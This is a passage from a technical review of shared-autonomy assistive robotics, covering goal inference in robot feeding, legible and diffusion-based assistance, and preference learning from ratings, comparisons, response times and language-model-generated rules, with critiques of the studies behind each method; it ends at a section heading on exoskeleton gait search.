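Suppose the cost-to-go is the distance left to travel, the glass is absent and the two bites are equally likely. Moving the fork 1 centimetre straight ahead brings it 0.95 centimetres closer to either bite. Moving it 1 centimetre towards one of the bites brings it 1 centimetre closer to the bite the user wants if the guess is right and 0.80 centimetres closer if it is wrong, an average of 0.90. The robot therefore moves straight ahead, and makes 95% of the progress it would make if it knew which bite the user wanted.

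As the robot comes to think the left bite is more likely, the best direction turns gradually left. In this symmetrical layout, it always points to the average position of the two bites, weighted by their probabilities.

| Belief in the left bite | Expected gain straight ahead | Expected gain towards the left bite | Best point to aim for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.90 | Midway between the bites |
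| 71% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 4.2 cm left of midway |
| 86% | 0.95 | 0.97 | 7.1 cm left of midway |
| 94% | 0.95 | 0.99 | 8.7 cm left of midway |

The robot can't postpone the choice for ever, because moving straight ahead gains less as the fork advances. After 20 centimetres, another centimetre gains only 0.71. When the fork is directly between the bites, any movement towards one takes it away from the other. If both bites are equally likely, the robot can then do nothing useful until the user gives another command. If one is likelier, moving towards it gains an amount equal to the difference between the two probabilities, so the robot's help depends on its confidence, much as it does in blending.

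### Speed without information gathering

Hindsight optimization is fast because it replaces one very hard problem with several easy ones, each with a known goal. Javdani and colleagues simplified these further by assuming that the user would stop steering and the robot would finish alone, so the robot didn't have to simulate the user's future commands. Their cost function is simple enough that a formula gives the cost-to-go directly, which lets the robot update 50 times a second. If the robot could grasp an object in 16 ways, it does 16 of these calculations and uses the smallest result as the object's cost-to-go.

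The same shortcut means that the robot never moves just to gather information. It might learn more by taking the fork to a place where users with different goals would push in clearly different directions. But the calculation treats that detour as wasted time because it assumes the robot is about to learn the goal anyway.

Javdani and colleagues argue that this suits shared autonomy, since the user is already steering and so provides information without being asked. They also cite earlier findings that people get frustrated when a machine treats them as a source of answers. In the fork example, moving ahead makes the user's next push more informative, even though the robot doesn't move for that purpose. After the robot has moved 20 centimetres straight ahead, the bites are 45 degrees to either side, and one push ahead and to the left raises its belief that the user wants the left bite from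 50% to 88%. The same push at the start would have raised it to only 71%.

The argument is weaker for someone who rests between breaths on a sip-and-puff device, because their ordinary commands give the robot information slowly. It also fails if one bite of food is directly behind the other, because moving forward does little to make the commands for the two differ.

### The grasping and feeding studies

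Javdani and colleagues compared hindsight optimization with the distance-based blending method in two studies. In the first, ten people used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, once with each method. All ten had experience in robotics, though none had used this system. With hindsight optimization, they finished faster and moved the joysticks less.

Even so, participants felt more in control with blending and tended to prefer it. On a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer hindsight optimization), the average was 2.9, although with ten people the difference from neutral was not statistically significant. One participant conceded that the new method was a little faster but added, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". Some of the people who preferred hindsight optimization had changed how they steered, letting the robot make most of the movements and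 nudging it towards the right object. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the robot.

The second study used a harder task. The researchers recruited 23 able-bodied people aged 19 to 59 from the local community and analysed results from 22. Each participant tried to line up a fork, held by a Kinova arm, above one of three bites of food. The robot then speared the bite and served it. The joystick had two axes and three modes. Each participant was to make five attempts with each of four methods: direct control, blending, hindsight optimization and full autonomy, in which the robot chose the bite. One person missed the blending trials because one of the robot's fingers broke.

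Hindsight optimization led to more successful attempts than direct control or blending. It was also faster and needed fewer mode changes and less joystick movement. Eight of the 22 participants never changed modes with it. Blending reduced joystick movement compared with direct control, but made no significant difference to success, time or mode changes. Full autonomy was the fastest method, but participants complained that it ignored which bite they wanted.

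Blending did poorly because it helped too late. On average, the robot took 29.4 seconds to reach the confidence threshold and assisted only 31% of the time. The hardest part of the task was turning the fork to point downwards, which came at the start and was the same for all three bites. Hindsight optimization helped with it immediately. One participant said that with blending, "most of the hard work was done by me".

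This time people liked hindsight optimization more than blending and ranked it higher, although they still felt less in control with it. Javdani and colleagues had expected people to accept more help when a task is hard, and the results of the two studies fit that expectation. But the studies differed in their participants as well as their tasks. Roboticists may be unusually comfortable steering an arm, and neither study included anyone with a motor impairment. The 31% figure also depends on measuring confidence by distance, and a rule based on the user's commands might have started helping sooner.

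The feeding study also exposed a fault in hindsight optimization. When the camera got a bite's location slightly wrong and the user tried to correct the fork, the robot kept moving the fork back to the wrong place. The robot accounted for uncertainty about which bite the user wanted, but not about where the bites were.

### A joystick whose meaning changes

Once the fork reaches the right bite, the user may want to cut, stab or scoop the food. *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions* (Jeon, Losey and Sadigh, 2020) presents a controller that changes what the joystick does as the robot becomes more confident about the goal. In the paper's simulations, the user controls an arm in front of two coffee cups with one left-right axis. At first, moving left or right chooses between the cups. Once the robot is confident about the cup, the same axis changes the grasp from the top to the side.

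A *latent action* is a short code, one or two numbers long, for a movement of the whole arm. People guide the arm through the task by hand, and a neural network learns to compress the recorded movements into such codes and to reconstruct the movements from them. The half that reconstructs the movement is the decoder. It calculates

$$a_h=\phi(z,x,b),$$

where $z$ is the joystick input, $x$ is the state of the arm and $b$ is the belief about the goal. The belief is what allows the same input to have a coarse effect early on and a fine one later. The robot then blends $a_h$ with assistance that pulls towards every goal in proportion to its probability, so at even odds it heads for the middle of the bites.

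Jeon and colleagues proved that, when the user and robot have equal shares, the arm keeps getting closer to the true goal $g^*$ as long as its remaining distance is more than

$$\frac{\sigma_h+(1-b(g^*))\,\sigma_r}{b(g^*)}.$$

Here $\sigma_h$ is the largest movement the joystick can command and $\sigma_r$ is the distance to the farthest other goal. At a belief of 50% this equals $2\sigma_h+\sigma_r$, which is more than the whole distance in the fork example, so the proof guarantees nothing. At 95% it is only slightly more than $\sigma_h$.

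High confidence can also trap the user at the wrong goal. If the robot is sure about one cup, left and right now adjust the grasp, and there may be no input left that moves the arm to the other cup. The researchers dealt with this during training by minimizing

$$\lVert a_h-a\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_g p(g)\log p(g).$$

The first term is the error in reconstructing a demonstrated movement $a$. In the second term, $p(g)$ is the share of possible joystick inputs that would move the arm towards goal $g$. This term is lowest when the shares are equal for all goals, so the network learns to keep every goal within reach. Simulated users who changed their minds late could switch cups only when the network was trained with this term.

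Ten able-bodied Stanford students, with an average age of 23.5, used a two-axis joystick to test the controller on a seven-jointed arm. They cut and picked up tofu, and moved a marshmallow through icing and then rice. The robot had learned from 20 minutes of demonstrations. Students finished fastest with both the learned joystick mapping and the assistance towards goals. With a conventional mapping and the same assistance, they kept the fork in a stabbing position throughout the marshmallow task, even when they needed to scoop.

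The robot in this study still had a fixed list of plates. What the joystick does also depends on how confident the robot is about the user's goal. The user can't see that confidence, so someone who misjudges it may expect the fork to travel and find that it tilts instead.

### Showing the user what the robot has inferred

Moving straight ahead is efficient while the goal is uncertain, but it gives the user no clue about what the robot has inferred. *Legible Shared Autonomy* describes a robot that makes its guess visible by exaggerating its movement towards the inferred goal. To measure how clear a movement is, the robot applies its user model to its own action:

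$$L(a)=\log P(a\mid x,g^*)-\log\max_{g\neq g^*}P(a\mid x,g).$$

Here $g^*$ is the goal the robot considers most likely. The score $L(a)$ is high if a user who wanted $g^*$ would be much more likely to make this movement than a user who wanted any other goal. The robot picks the action with the highest value of $\lambda L(a)$ minus the distance that would remain to $g^*$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much clarity matters, and at $\lambda=0$ the robot takes the direct path.

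In the fork example with $\beta=2$, moving directly towards the left bite scores 0.40, and moving 45 degrees to the left of straight ahead scores 0.89. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the 45-degree direction is the best overall. The fork then gets 0.89 centimetres closer to the bite for each centimetre it moves, instead of 1, but the user can see sooner which bite the robot has inferred.

The robot's share of control depends on both confidence and distance. With the settings in the studies, it works out as

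$$\alpha=0.4+0.4\,c\,p.$$

The confidence factor $c$ rises from 0 at a belief of 60% to 1 at a belief of 100%. The proximity factor $p$ is 0 when the distance to the goal is at least 80% of the workspace size, and reaches 1 when the distance falls to 10%. At a belief of 80% and a distance of 45%, both factors are 0.5 and so is the robot's share of the command. If the user lets go of the joystick, the robot takes over completely. While the user steers, the robot supplies 40% of the command even when it cannot tell which goal is right, and all of that 40% is directed towards a single guessed goal.

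Twenty people tried the method in a two-dimensional simulation with two targets so close together that the direct paths to them looked almost the same. Halfway through each of 15 trials, the program paused and asked whether the robot had understood them and which target it had inferred.

| Weight on clarity ($\lambda$) | Felt understood | Named the inferred target correctly | Intuitiveness (out of 10) | Collaboration (out of 10) |
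|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 54% | 3.90 | 4.25 |
| 5 | 96% | 96% | 6.70 | 7.00 |
| 10 | 99% | 99% | 8.35 | 6.95 |

With the direct path, people did little better than chance at identifying which target the robot had inferred. Raising $\lambda$ from 5 to 10 did not improve collaboration, and some participants found the stronger setting too assertive.

Fifteen people then used a six-jointed arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 centimetres apart. With legible motion, their average joystick input fell by 27%, while the time per trial rose by 12%, from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. Because the trials were longer, total joystick input fell by less, about 18%. Ratings of the robot's intuitiveness rose from 5.1 to 8.3 out of 10.

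*Legible Shared Autonomy* does not report the ages, backgrounds or disabilities of either group, so its results may not hold for people with motor impairments. If the reduction in steering did carry over to them, it would be valuable.

Both studies used layouts that made the direct path ambiguous, and neither tested what happens when the robot is confident about the wrong goal. In that case, the exaggerated movement would let the user see the mistake sooner, but it would also take the arm further from the object the user wanted while the robot had its largest share of control.

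### Assistance learned from demonstrations

Another approach, described in *To the Noise and Back* (2023), does not need a list of goals. It uses a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to remove random noise from examples, in this case an expert's movements. The software adds some noise to the user's command and then removes it, which shifts the command towards something an expert might have done in that situation. Adding more noise gives more help but preserves less of what the user intended.

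Such software can make a movement steadier without knowing where the user is going, but it can also steer toward the wrong goal. In a simulated task, the training data included examples of pushing a block into a green zone and into a red one. The assistance could push the block into the red zone even though the simulated user always wanted the green one.

Diffusion usually takes many steps, which slows the robot's response. *FlashBack* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2025) treats the user's command as an expert movement with noise added, and trains a second network to remove the noise in one step. In a simulated spacecraft landing, this took about 1 to 2 milliseconds, compared with 10 to 19 for the older multi-step method. A simulated pilot with delayed reactions landed safely 40% of the time alone, 76% with the older method and 88% with the new one. A simulated pilot whose commands were too weak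 did better with the older method, landing safely 93% of the time compared with 80% with the new one. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024) leaves more to the user by executing either the user's command or the diffusion model's at each moment, instead of always correcting the user.

More recent systems use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written or spoken instruction into arm movements. *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines the output of one such model with the user's commands in three ways. *Takeover* gives the user full control whenever they touch the joystick, and *equal blending* gives the user and the robot half the control each. The *agreement* rule gives the robot almost all the control when the two commands point the same way, half when they are at right angles and almost none when they are opposed. In all three, the robot moves on its own when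 the user gives no command.

Fourteen able-bodied people tried these in simulation, and 13 of them also used a real arm:

| Control | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| User alone | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Equal blending | 44.0% | 64.3% |
| Agreement | 75.0% | 67.2% |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% |

Equal blending gave no benefit in simulation, probably because one task required people to keep moving in the opposite direction from the model. A fixed share of control works badly when the robot is persistently wrong. The other two rules let the user correct the robot, and neither has to estimate a goal or a confidence level. Zhou and colleagues also visited a 40-year-old man with quadriplegia, an expert at controlling robots. On the real arm, he finished 15.5% sooner with assistance and succeeded equally often, but he preferred to steer himself.

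Fu and colleagues compared their own system, which infers goals from the joystick, with SAPS and other methods. Their 12 participants, recruited on a university campus, told SAPS aloud what they wanted, an advantage the goal-inferring system didn't have. Eight still ranked SAPS last, and some said it often resisted their inputs. Eleven preferred the goal-inferring system, in which the robot's share never exceeded 0.1. That system was about as fast and successful as manual control, so its main benefit was that users spent less time steering.

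Song and colleagues avoid averaging altogether. If a model heads for the left bite while the user pushes towards the right one, equal blending sends the fork between them, where there is no food. Their system instead treats the joystick command as a noisy measurement of the movement the user intends, and applies Bayes' rule:

$$p(a\mid u)\propto p(u\mid a)\,p(a).$$

The model gives $p(a)$, the probability of each movement before the user intervenes. The system looks for a movement that is plausible under the model and fits the user's command. How closely the robot follows the command depends on a setting for how noisy that command is.

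Designers also disagree about who should have more control near the object. *Legible Shared Autonomy* gives the robot its largest share of control there. Song and colleagues give the robot its smallest share there, because their model fails most often when the robot is gripping or releasing an object. The feeding study supports their choice, since its robot had only a rough estimate of where the food was and needed the user to make the last small correction.

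## How does the robot learn the way a user wants a task done?

A robot can know which bite the user wants without knowing how fast to bring it, how much room to leave around the glass or whether to speak before it moves. Joystick commands carry little information about these preferences, so the robot usually has to ask the user to rate settings, choose between them or describe what they would like.

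### What preferences cover

*A Taxonomy of Preferences for Physically Assistive Robots* (Canal, Alenyà and Torras) separates preferences about which action the robot takes from preferences about how it carries the action out. When a robot puts a shoe on a user, the user may care which way it slides the shoe on and whether it gives a warning. The user may also care how fast the robot moves, how much force it uses and how long the foot has to stay in the air.

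A preference can apply to every task or only to one, and in this scheme the more specific preference takes priority when two conflict. Preferences can also depend on the time of day and who is with the user. The researchers invented an 80-year-old user with a healing right arm who likes medium speed in general but slow feeding in the morning. She can hold her foot up for 30 seconds when she is alone and for a minute when a relative is helping.

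The taxonomy treats impairments as preferences, so someone who cannot move an arm is treated as preferring not to use it. This is convenient for planning software, but it makes preference harder to distinguish from ability. Canal and colleagues left safety out of the taxonomy because they think users should not be able to change the safety level.

People often want opposite things from a feeding robot. The 21 people in the study by Jenamani and colleagues made 46 types of request. One wanted the robot to move as fast as it could until just before it reached their head, while another had a tracheostomy and needed to eat slowly. One wanted the robot to choose the bites during social meals, while another said that pressing a switch and then waiting felt like losing control. When *WAFFLE* compared ways of timing bites, its own method, which uses wearable sensors, got 87% of first-place votes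 from people eating alone and 67% from people eating in company. The least popular method was responding to an open mouth, particularly in company, where it interrupted the conversation.

*Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) studied how fast a robot that fetches things moves, how far from the user it stops and how often it announces what it is doing. Someone with a spinal cord injury may want it to stop further away to protect their wheelchair.

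Designers can turn such preferences into numbers. *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025) simulates care tasks in which each person has preferred ranges of force and speed, and a penalty for repeated new contacts discourages the robot from poking. Robots did worse with simulated people whose combination of preferences they had not encountered before, even though they received those preferences as input.

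### Ratings and comparisons

The simplest way to learn a preference is to ask the user for an absolute rating, such as "slow", "medium" or "fast", or a score for a setting. This takes only one answer per setting. But because people mean different things by "slow", as Shankar and colleagues point out, many researchers ask users to compare two options instead.

The standard model for such choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each option a utility, a number standing for how much the user likes it, and says that the user chooses option $A$ over option $B$ with probability

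$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(U(A)-U(B))\big)}.$$

The user chooses $A$ 50% of the time if the utilities are equal, 73% if $A$'s utility is higher by 1, 88% if it is higher by 2, and 95% if it is higher by 3. This is the same noisily rational model of the user as before, with two options, $\beta=1$ and utility in place of reward.

Suppose the fork can pass 2, 6 or 10 centimetres from the glass, and the user's utilities for these distances are 0, 1 and 2. The user then chooses 6 over 2 with probability 73%, and 10 over 6 with the same probability. The model implies that they choose 10 over 2 with probability 88%, so a robot that has learned the first two probabilities does not need to ask the user to compare 10 with 2.

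The model alone gives the robot no idea how the user would feel about 7 centimetres. A *Gaussian-process prior* fills such gaps by assuming that similar options have similar utilities. Before the user answers anything, the robot treats the utilities as uncertain quantities with a joint bell-shaped distribution. The correlation between any two of them falls as the options get further apart, often according to

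$$k(x,x')=\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are here two distances from the glass and $\ell$ is a length that the designer chooses. If $\ell$ is 4 centimetres, the correlation is 0.97 for distances 1 centimetre apart, 0.61 for distances 4 centimetres apart and 0.01 for distances 12 centimetres apart.

If the robot were given a utility of 1 above average for leaving 6 centimetres, it would estimate 0.97 above average for 7 centimetres and 0.61 for 10. The standard deviation of each estimate, which is 1 before any answers, would fall to 0.25 at 7 centimetres but only to 0.80 at 10. These uncertainties help the robot decide what to ask next. Users give choices instead of utilities, so the software combines this prior with the Bradley–Terry probability of each answer and approximates the result.

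If $\ell$ is too long, the robot will smooth over a sudden change in how the user feels, such as being comfortable at 3 centimetres but alarmed at 2. If it is too short, the robot learns little about other options from each answer and has to ask more questions.

### Choices that run in circles

Both models give each option a single number, so a user who prefers $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$ must also prefer $A$ to $C$, a property called transitivity. A user's answers can still form a circle by chance. The model treats such circles as noise. In the example with utilities of 0, 1 and 2, they occur about 13% of the time when the user compares each pair once.

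Some circular preferences are consistent rather than the result of noise. Suppose a robot can deliver a bite in 10 seconds, passing 2 centimetres from the glass, in 12 seconds, passing 4 centimetres from it, or in 14 seconds, passing 6 centimetres from it. The user doesn't care about a difference of 2 seconds, so they choose 12 seconds over 10 and 14 over 12 for the extra room. But they notice a difference of 4 seconds, so they choose 10 seconds over 14. The psychologist Amos Tversky described preferences of this sort in 1969.

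*Label ranking* allows for circular preferences by treating every pair of options as a separate question. The robot therefore can't work out one answer from others, so it needs to ask about all $m(m-1)/2$ pairs of $m$ options, which is 45 questions for ten options and 190 for twenty. A circle also leaves the robot without a clear favourite. If it counts how many comparisons each option wins, the three deliveries tie.

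Shankar and colleagues motivate label ranking with a user who prefers fast robots to slow ones and silent robots to talkative ones, but strongly dislikes a robot that is both fast and silent because it might startle them. This is a reason to give each combination of settings its own utility instead of adding separate scores for speed and silence. These preferences need not be circular, since the user could consistently rank fast and talkative first and fast and silent last. A Bradley–Terry model over whole combinations can represent this ranking with fewer questions than label ranking needs.

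Preferences also change with the situation. One of the two people who tested FEAST at home had set the robot to wait 100 seconds before continuing on its own. At a meal with company, they kept watching the countdown while trying to follow the conversation, and decided to set a much longer wait next time. A designer can make the situation another input to the utility, but the robot then needs evidence from each situation. Newman (2024), in *Assistive value alignment using in-situ naturalistic human behaviors*, argues that robots should learn during the task, because what people say about a situation in the abstract may not match what they want when they are in it.

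### What hesitation adds to a choice

A choice shows which option someone prefers, but not how strongly. People tend to decide faster when their preference is strong, so a robot can learn more by timing the answer, without any extra effort from the user.

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses a drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. If $v$ is the strength of the preference and $a$ is the threshold, the model gives

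$$P(\text{better option})=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-2av)},\qquad E[t]=\frac{a}{v}\tanh(av).$$

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a utility difference of $2av$. The second gives the average decision time, which is $a^2$ when the person has no preference. With $a=1$, the two compare as follows:

| Utility difference | Chance of choosing the better option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
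| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

The choices in the last two rows are nearly identical, so a robot would need a great many questions to tell the rows apart by choices alone, but the decision time falls by almost half from one row to the next. When preferences are weak, the decision time changes little, so it adds little to what the robot learns from the choice.

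The method combines choices and decision times by scoring each choice as 1 or −1, then dividing the average score by the average decision time to estimate $v/a$. In simulations based on three datasets of real choices and response times, it picked the wrong favourite less often than methods that used choices alone. In *Personalizing Robot Assistance under Uncertainty about the Human*, a 2025 thesis that uses robot-assisted dressing as an example, Li reports up to 55% fewer such errors.

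The method assumes that everything besides deciding, such as reading the question, takes a constant amount of time. Ignoring that time made little difference in the simulations. But someone answering through a sip-and-puff device may be slow because of fatigue or a failed breath, and a robot could mistake the delay for a weak preference. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) partly protects against this with a training method that keeps small errors in the timing model from biasing the learned preferences. The training method wouldn't help if response times mostly reflected the user's physical difficulty in answering.

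### Three ways of asking people with paralysis

Shankar and colleagues tested how tiring these methods are for their intended users. They recruited ten adults with partial or complete paralysis affecting their arms, from conditions such as stroke, spinal cord injury and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. The participants' average age was 45, and their average score on a standard measure of physical independence was 48.1 out of 91. All could speak or type.

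They watched videos of a mobile manipulator fetching things in a kitchen and putting them down near a user, filmed from above and from the user's viewpoint. Each participant then gave preferences about speed, distance and announcements in three ways, in varying order:

- a questionnaire, in which they picked a level for each setting in seven situations;
- pairwise choices, which needed 153 comparisons to cover every pair for label ranking;
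- open-ended remarks, spoken or typed.

The questionnaire took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average and the remarks took 6 minutes 16 seconds. The remarks ranged from 4 to 226 words and averaged 73. The researchers stopped the pairwise choices after 30 minutes, when participants had completed about 41 of the 153. At that pace, the full set would have taken nearly two hours.

Participants rated the workload of each method using NASA-TLX. The average burden was lower for remarks than for pairwise choices on all six scales. Compared with the questionnaire method, remarks were less mentally and physically demanding and people felt they had done better, but average effort and frustration were slightly higher. Shankar and colleagues attribute the higher effort and frustration to one participant who was exhausted from doing the pairwise choices immediately beforehand. Without that person, both were also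 lower for remarks, but dropping one of ten participants after seeing the results is weak support for a small difference. The researchers call the reduction in workload significant but give no p-values.

The difference from pairwise choices is large enough to be convincing, but the comparison is with asking about *every* pair. Methods that choose informative pairs ask far fewer questions. Shankar and colleagues argue that even these methods ask too many, but they did not test any of them.

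The questionnaire is the stronger alternative to remarks, since it was two minutes faster and about as easy. However, researchers must write a new questionnaire for each new ability or situation, while users can comment on anything. This difference matters more as robots do more things. For three settings in one kitchen task, the study gives little reason to abandon the questionnaire, particularly since it didn't compare how the robot would behave under each method.

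### From a remark to a decision tree

Shankar and colleagues use language models to translate remarks that don't name a setting, such as "that scared me", into rules the robot can follow. The software starts with the user's medical background, the stages of the task, the permitted levels of each setting and the user's remarks.

A model first sorts this information into categories from the Occupational Therapy Practice Framework, a clinical standard for describing how someone's abilities, habits and surroundings affect daily life. This is meant to identify the reason behind a remark, since a user might want a slower robot because of limited movement or to feel safe. The model then goes through the task one stage at a time, writing a default level for each setting, any exceptions and a reason for each. For one user who had had a stroke, it set a medium distance by default but a greater one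 when the robot approached the user's side, because the user was uncomfortable when the robot entered their personal space.

Next, the model turns the rules for each setting into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a level such as "slow". The software repeats the whole process ten times. A second model, from a different company, then scores the ten sets of trees. It checks that each question is about just one observable fact, that the yes and no branches differ, and that every path ends in a permitted level, and it deducts points for each fault. The software selects the set with the highest score. If none of the ten is perfect, a person has to review the result.

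The researchers checked several stages separately. Two experts found all 42 rules in the finished trees. When the researchers deliberately put faults into 360 sets of trees, the judge scored 97% of them correctly. Three occupational therapists rated the model's clinical reasoning on five-point scales and were within a point of each other on 93% of the items. They marked it down for misusing some terms and for not anticipating needs from the diagnosis alone. They also rated the final rules on safety and fit with the user's wishes, and were within a point of each other on 90% of the items.

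Those percentages measure agreement between therapists, so they would be just as high if all three had given poor ratings. Shankar and colleagues do report that the therapists judged the rules faithful and free of physical or practical risks. The therapists' remaining complaint was that the rules couldn't adapt as a user grew more comfortable. The participants reviewed the rules made from their own remarks, largely agreed that the settings were appropriate, and said they would be willing to use the robot.

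### Does the check make the robot safe?

Shankar and colleagues say that their judge guarantees safety, but they instruct it to ignore clinical logic and score only the structure of the trees. A tree that sends the robot towards a frightened user at top speed would get full marks if its questions were clear and every path ended in a permitted level. Similarly, the 42 out of 42 result shows only that the trees preserve every rule, not that the rules are right.

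Other safeguards against bad rules are the designers' restrictions on which levels the trees can select, and lower-level software and hardware that are supposed to limit the robot's movements and prevent collisions. The study did not test those limits because the finished trees never controlled a robot. The therapists' review is the best evidence that the rules were sensible, but a home user would not normally have three therapists to check each change.

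The videos also showed participants smooth, reliable handling that the robot might not achieve alone, because a person remotely controlled its arm during filming. The robot drove and spoke by itself. Shankar and colleagues cite research in which people reacted similarly to videos and to real robots in simple tasks. But speed and distance may still feel different when a heavy machine approaches a person's own wheelchair, which is the kind of mismatch Newman warns about.

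### Letting users correct the rules

FEAST also turns spoken or typed requests into changes to the robot's program. Jenamani and colleagues tried it on a real robot during six meals in users' homes. A language model can change a setting only within a fixed range, such as a wait of 5 to 100 seconds, and can add only three kinds of step: pausing, waiting for a gesture and moving the arm back. The software rejects any other change and tells the user what has changed.

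That last step proved important when one user asked to press a button to finish taking a sip, and the model applied the change to the fork and the wiping tool as well. The checks could not catch the mistake because the change was valid and within the permitted ranges. The user found it by reading the summary and questioning the system, and corrected it after several attempts. A language model also generates the explanations, so they can be wrong.

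A request can fail because the robot has no setting for it. The same user wanted more ranch dressing on potato wedges than on chicken, but FEAST had only one setting for dipping, which the user had to keep changing between bites. By the researchers' count, FEAST could handle 36 of the 46 types of request from their earlier study, compared with 17 and 15 for two other feeding systems.

Users may also tire of making requests. *Coloring Between the Lines* (Silver, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that learns and remembers a user's preferences from one meal to the next. It starts with the designer's constraints, such as avoiding collisions, and adds learned ones, such as how much the arm may block the user's view. The learned constraints only narrow the permitted options, so a mistaken one can make the robot annoying but not unsafe, provided the designer's constraints are correct.

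In an online study, 60 people described their preferences for a series of five imagined meals. From the second meal on, they significantly preferred this robot's choices to those of a version that didn't learn. Constraints don't suit every wish, though. "Keep my view clear" is easy to write as a constraint, but "as fast as possible" needs a utility or cost function.

### Can people tell when the robot follows their preferences?

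Users can correct a robot only if they notice when it gets a preference wrong. In *Are Preferences Useful for Better Assistance?*, Canal, Torras and Alenyà (2021) tested whether 30 able-bodied people, aged 20 to 39 and mostly men, would notice. Robot arms offered them an empty spoon, put a shoe on them and helped them into a jacket. Before each task, participants chose how fast the robot should move, how often it should speak and one setting specific to the task, such as how close the spoon should come. For the shoe and jacket, they could pretend to have an injury.

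The robot did each task twice. For two of the three tasks, it followed the person's preferences in one run and deliberately different ones in the other. For the remaining task, it behaved the same way in both runs, ignoring their preferences. Participants then said which run had used their preferences, or that they weren't sure.

Participants were right 72% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. The figure was 80% for the shoe, 70% for the jacket and 67% for feeding. Their most common mistake was thinking the robot had used preferences when it hadn't. Some said afterwards that they had assumed one of the runs must be using preferences, although the researchers had warned them otherwise.

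Feeding may have been hardest because the researchers had kept its range of speeds narrow for safety, which made the runs more alike. The planning software could also override a preference. For example, the robot could speak to a user who had asked for silence, to explain that it would not put the spoon in their mouth.

Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, whether the interaction was more pleasant when the robot used their preferences. The average was 4.02 when one run had used them and 3.27 when neither had. This result is weaker than the recognition result because the question assumes that people know which run used their preferences, and answers leaned towards "yes" even when neither run had. But the recognition result comes from the easiest case, in which people had just chosen their settings and could compare the robot with one set to behave differently.

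## How can the robot search many safe options with few questions?

Comparing every pair of options took too long even with the 18 combinations of settings that Shankar and colleagues tested. Six settings with ten levels each make a million combinations and about 500 billion pairs. If the user tires after a few dozen questions, the robot can try only a tiny fraction of the options and must estimate how much the user would like the rest. It must also keep dangerous options out of the search.

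In theory, 20 yes-or-no answers can single out one option in a million, because each answer can halve the remaining options. But the user would have to answer questions such as "Is your favourite in this half of the list?" without having tried the options. People find it much easier to say which of two options they liked better, though the robot usually learns less from each answer.

### Computing the options in advance

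Much of the research on this problem uses exoskeletons that walk for their wearer. Atalante, made by Wandercraft, has 12 motorized joints and can walk without crutches while carrying someone whose legs are completely paralysed. Engineers describe each *gait*, or repeating pattern of steps, by parameters such as step length, step duration and how far the pelvis tilts.

A program can compute a gait before anyone tries it by searching for joint movements that keep a chosen quantity low and respect the machine's physical limits. The movements must also form a stable cycle, so that the exoskeleton returns to the same pattern after each foot hits the ground. Because this calculation is slow, engineers run it in advance for a grid of parameter values and store the results in a *gait library*.

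The library doesn't show which gait each person will find comfortable. Researchers often tune exoskeletons by measuring how much energy the wearer uses, but Atalante does the walking itself, so energy use is a poor measure of comfort. The wearer has to try some gaits and compare them.

### CoSpar, step by step

Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, used an algorithm called CoSpar to choose which gaits the wearer tries. It keeps a *posterior*, which is the robot's belief about the utility of every gait after taking the wearer's answers into account, and repeats these steps:

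1. Draw one utility for every gait at random from the posterior, and pick the gait with the highest number.
2. Let the wearer walk with that gait for as long as they need to judge it.
3. Ask whether they liked it more or less than the previous one. "No preference" is an acceptable answer.
4. Let them suggest a change, such as a slightly longer step.
5. Update the posterior with the answer and any suggestion.

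The posterior starts as a Gaussian-process prior, so each answer also affects the estimates for similar gaits that the wearer hasn't tried. If the posterior after $t-1$ rounds has mean $\mu_{t-1}$ and covariance $\Sigma_{t-1}$, the first step is

$$f\sim\mathcal N(\mu_{t-1},\Sigma_{t-1}),\qquad a_t=\arg\max_a f(a).$$

This is known as *Thompson sampling*. Suppose the wearer has often tried 12-centimetre steps, and their estimated utility is 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The wearer has never tried 16-centimetre steps, whose estimate is 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.6. If the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, the longer step has the higher utility in 38% of random draws, so the wearer will probably try it soon. A familiar step length with an estimate of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2 would beat 12 centimetres only about once in 5,000 draws. The algorithm therefore mostly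 tests gaits that are good or could turn out to be, and rarely tests gaits that are probably bad.

CoSpar treats a suggestion as a comparison that the suggested gait won. It can give the suggestion less weight than a real comparison because a wearer may ask for a faster gait and then find it uncomfortable, as Tucker, Li and colleagues (2022) explain in *POLAR*, which presents a software toolbox for this kind of learning. Suggestions still helped in every simulated version of CoSpar.

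If the wearer compares each gait with the one before it, 20 trials give 19 comparisons, whereas presenting the gaits in separate pairs gives only ten. Comparing each gait with several earlier ones would give even more, but wearers had trouble remembering more than two trials at once.

Three able-bodied people tested CoSpar on Atalante, choosing among 15 step lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres. After 20 trials each, they walked with the gaits that CoSpar had rated highest, average and lowest, and ranked them without knowing which was which. All three rankings matched the predictions. Three random rankings would all match only once in 216 times, so CoSpar had learned something, but the check didn't compare the top-rated gait with those rated nearly as high. One of the three people also searched two pairs of parameters, step length with duration and step length with width, and again the ranking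 matched.

### LineCoSpar and the million gaits

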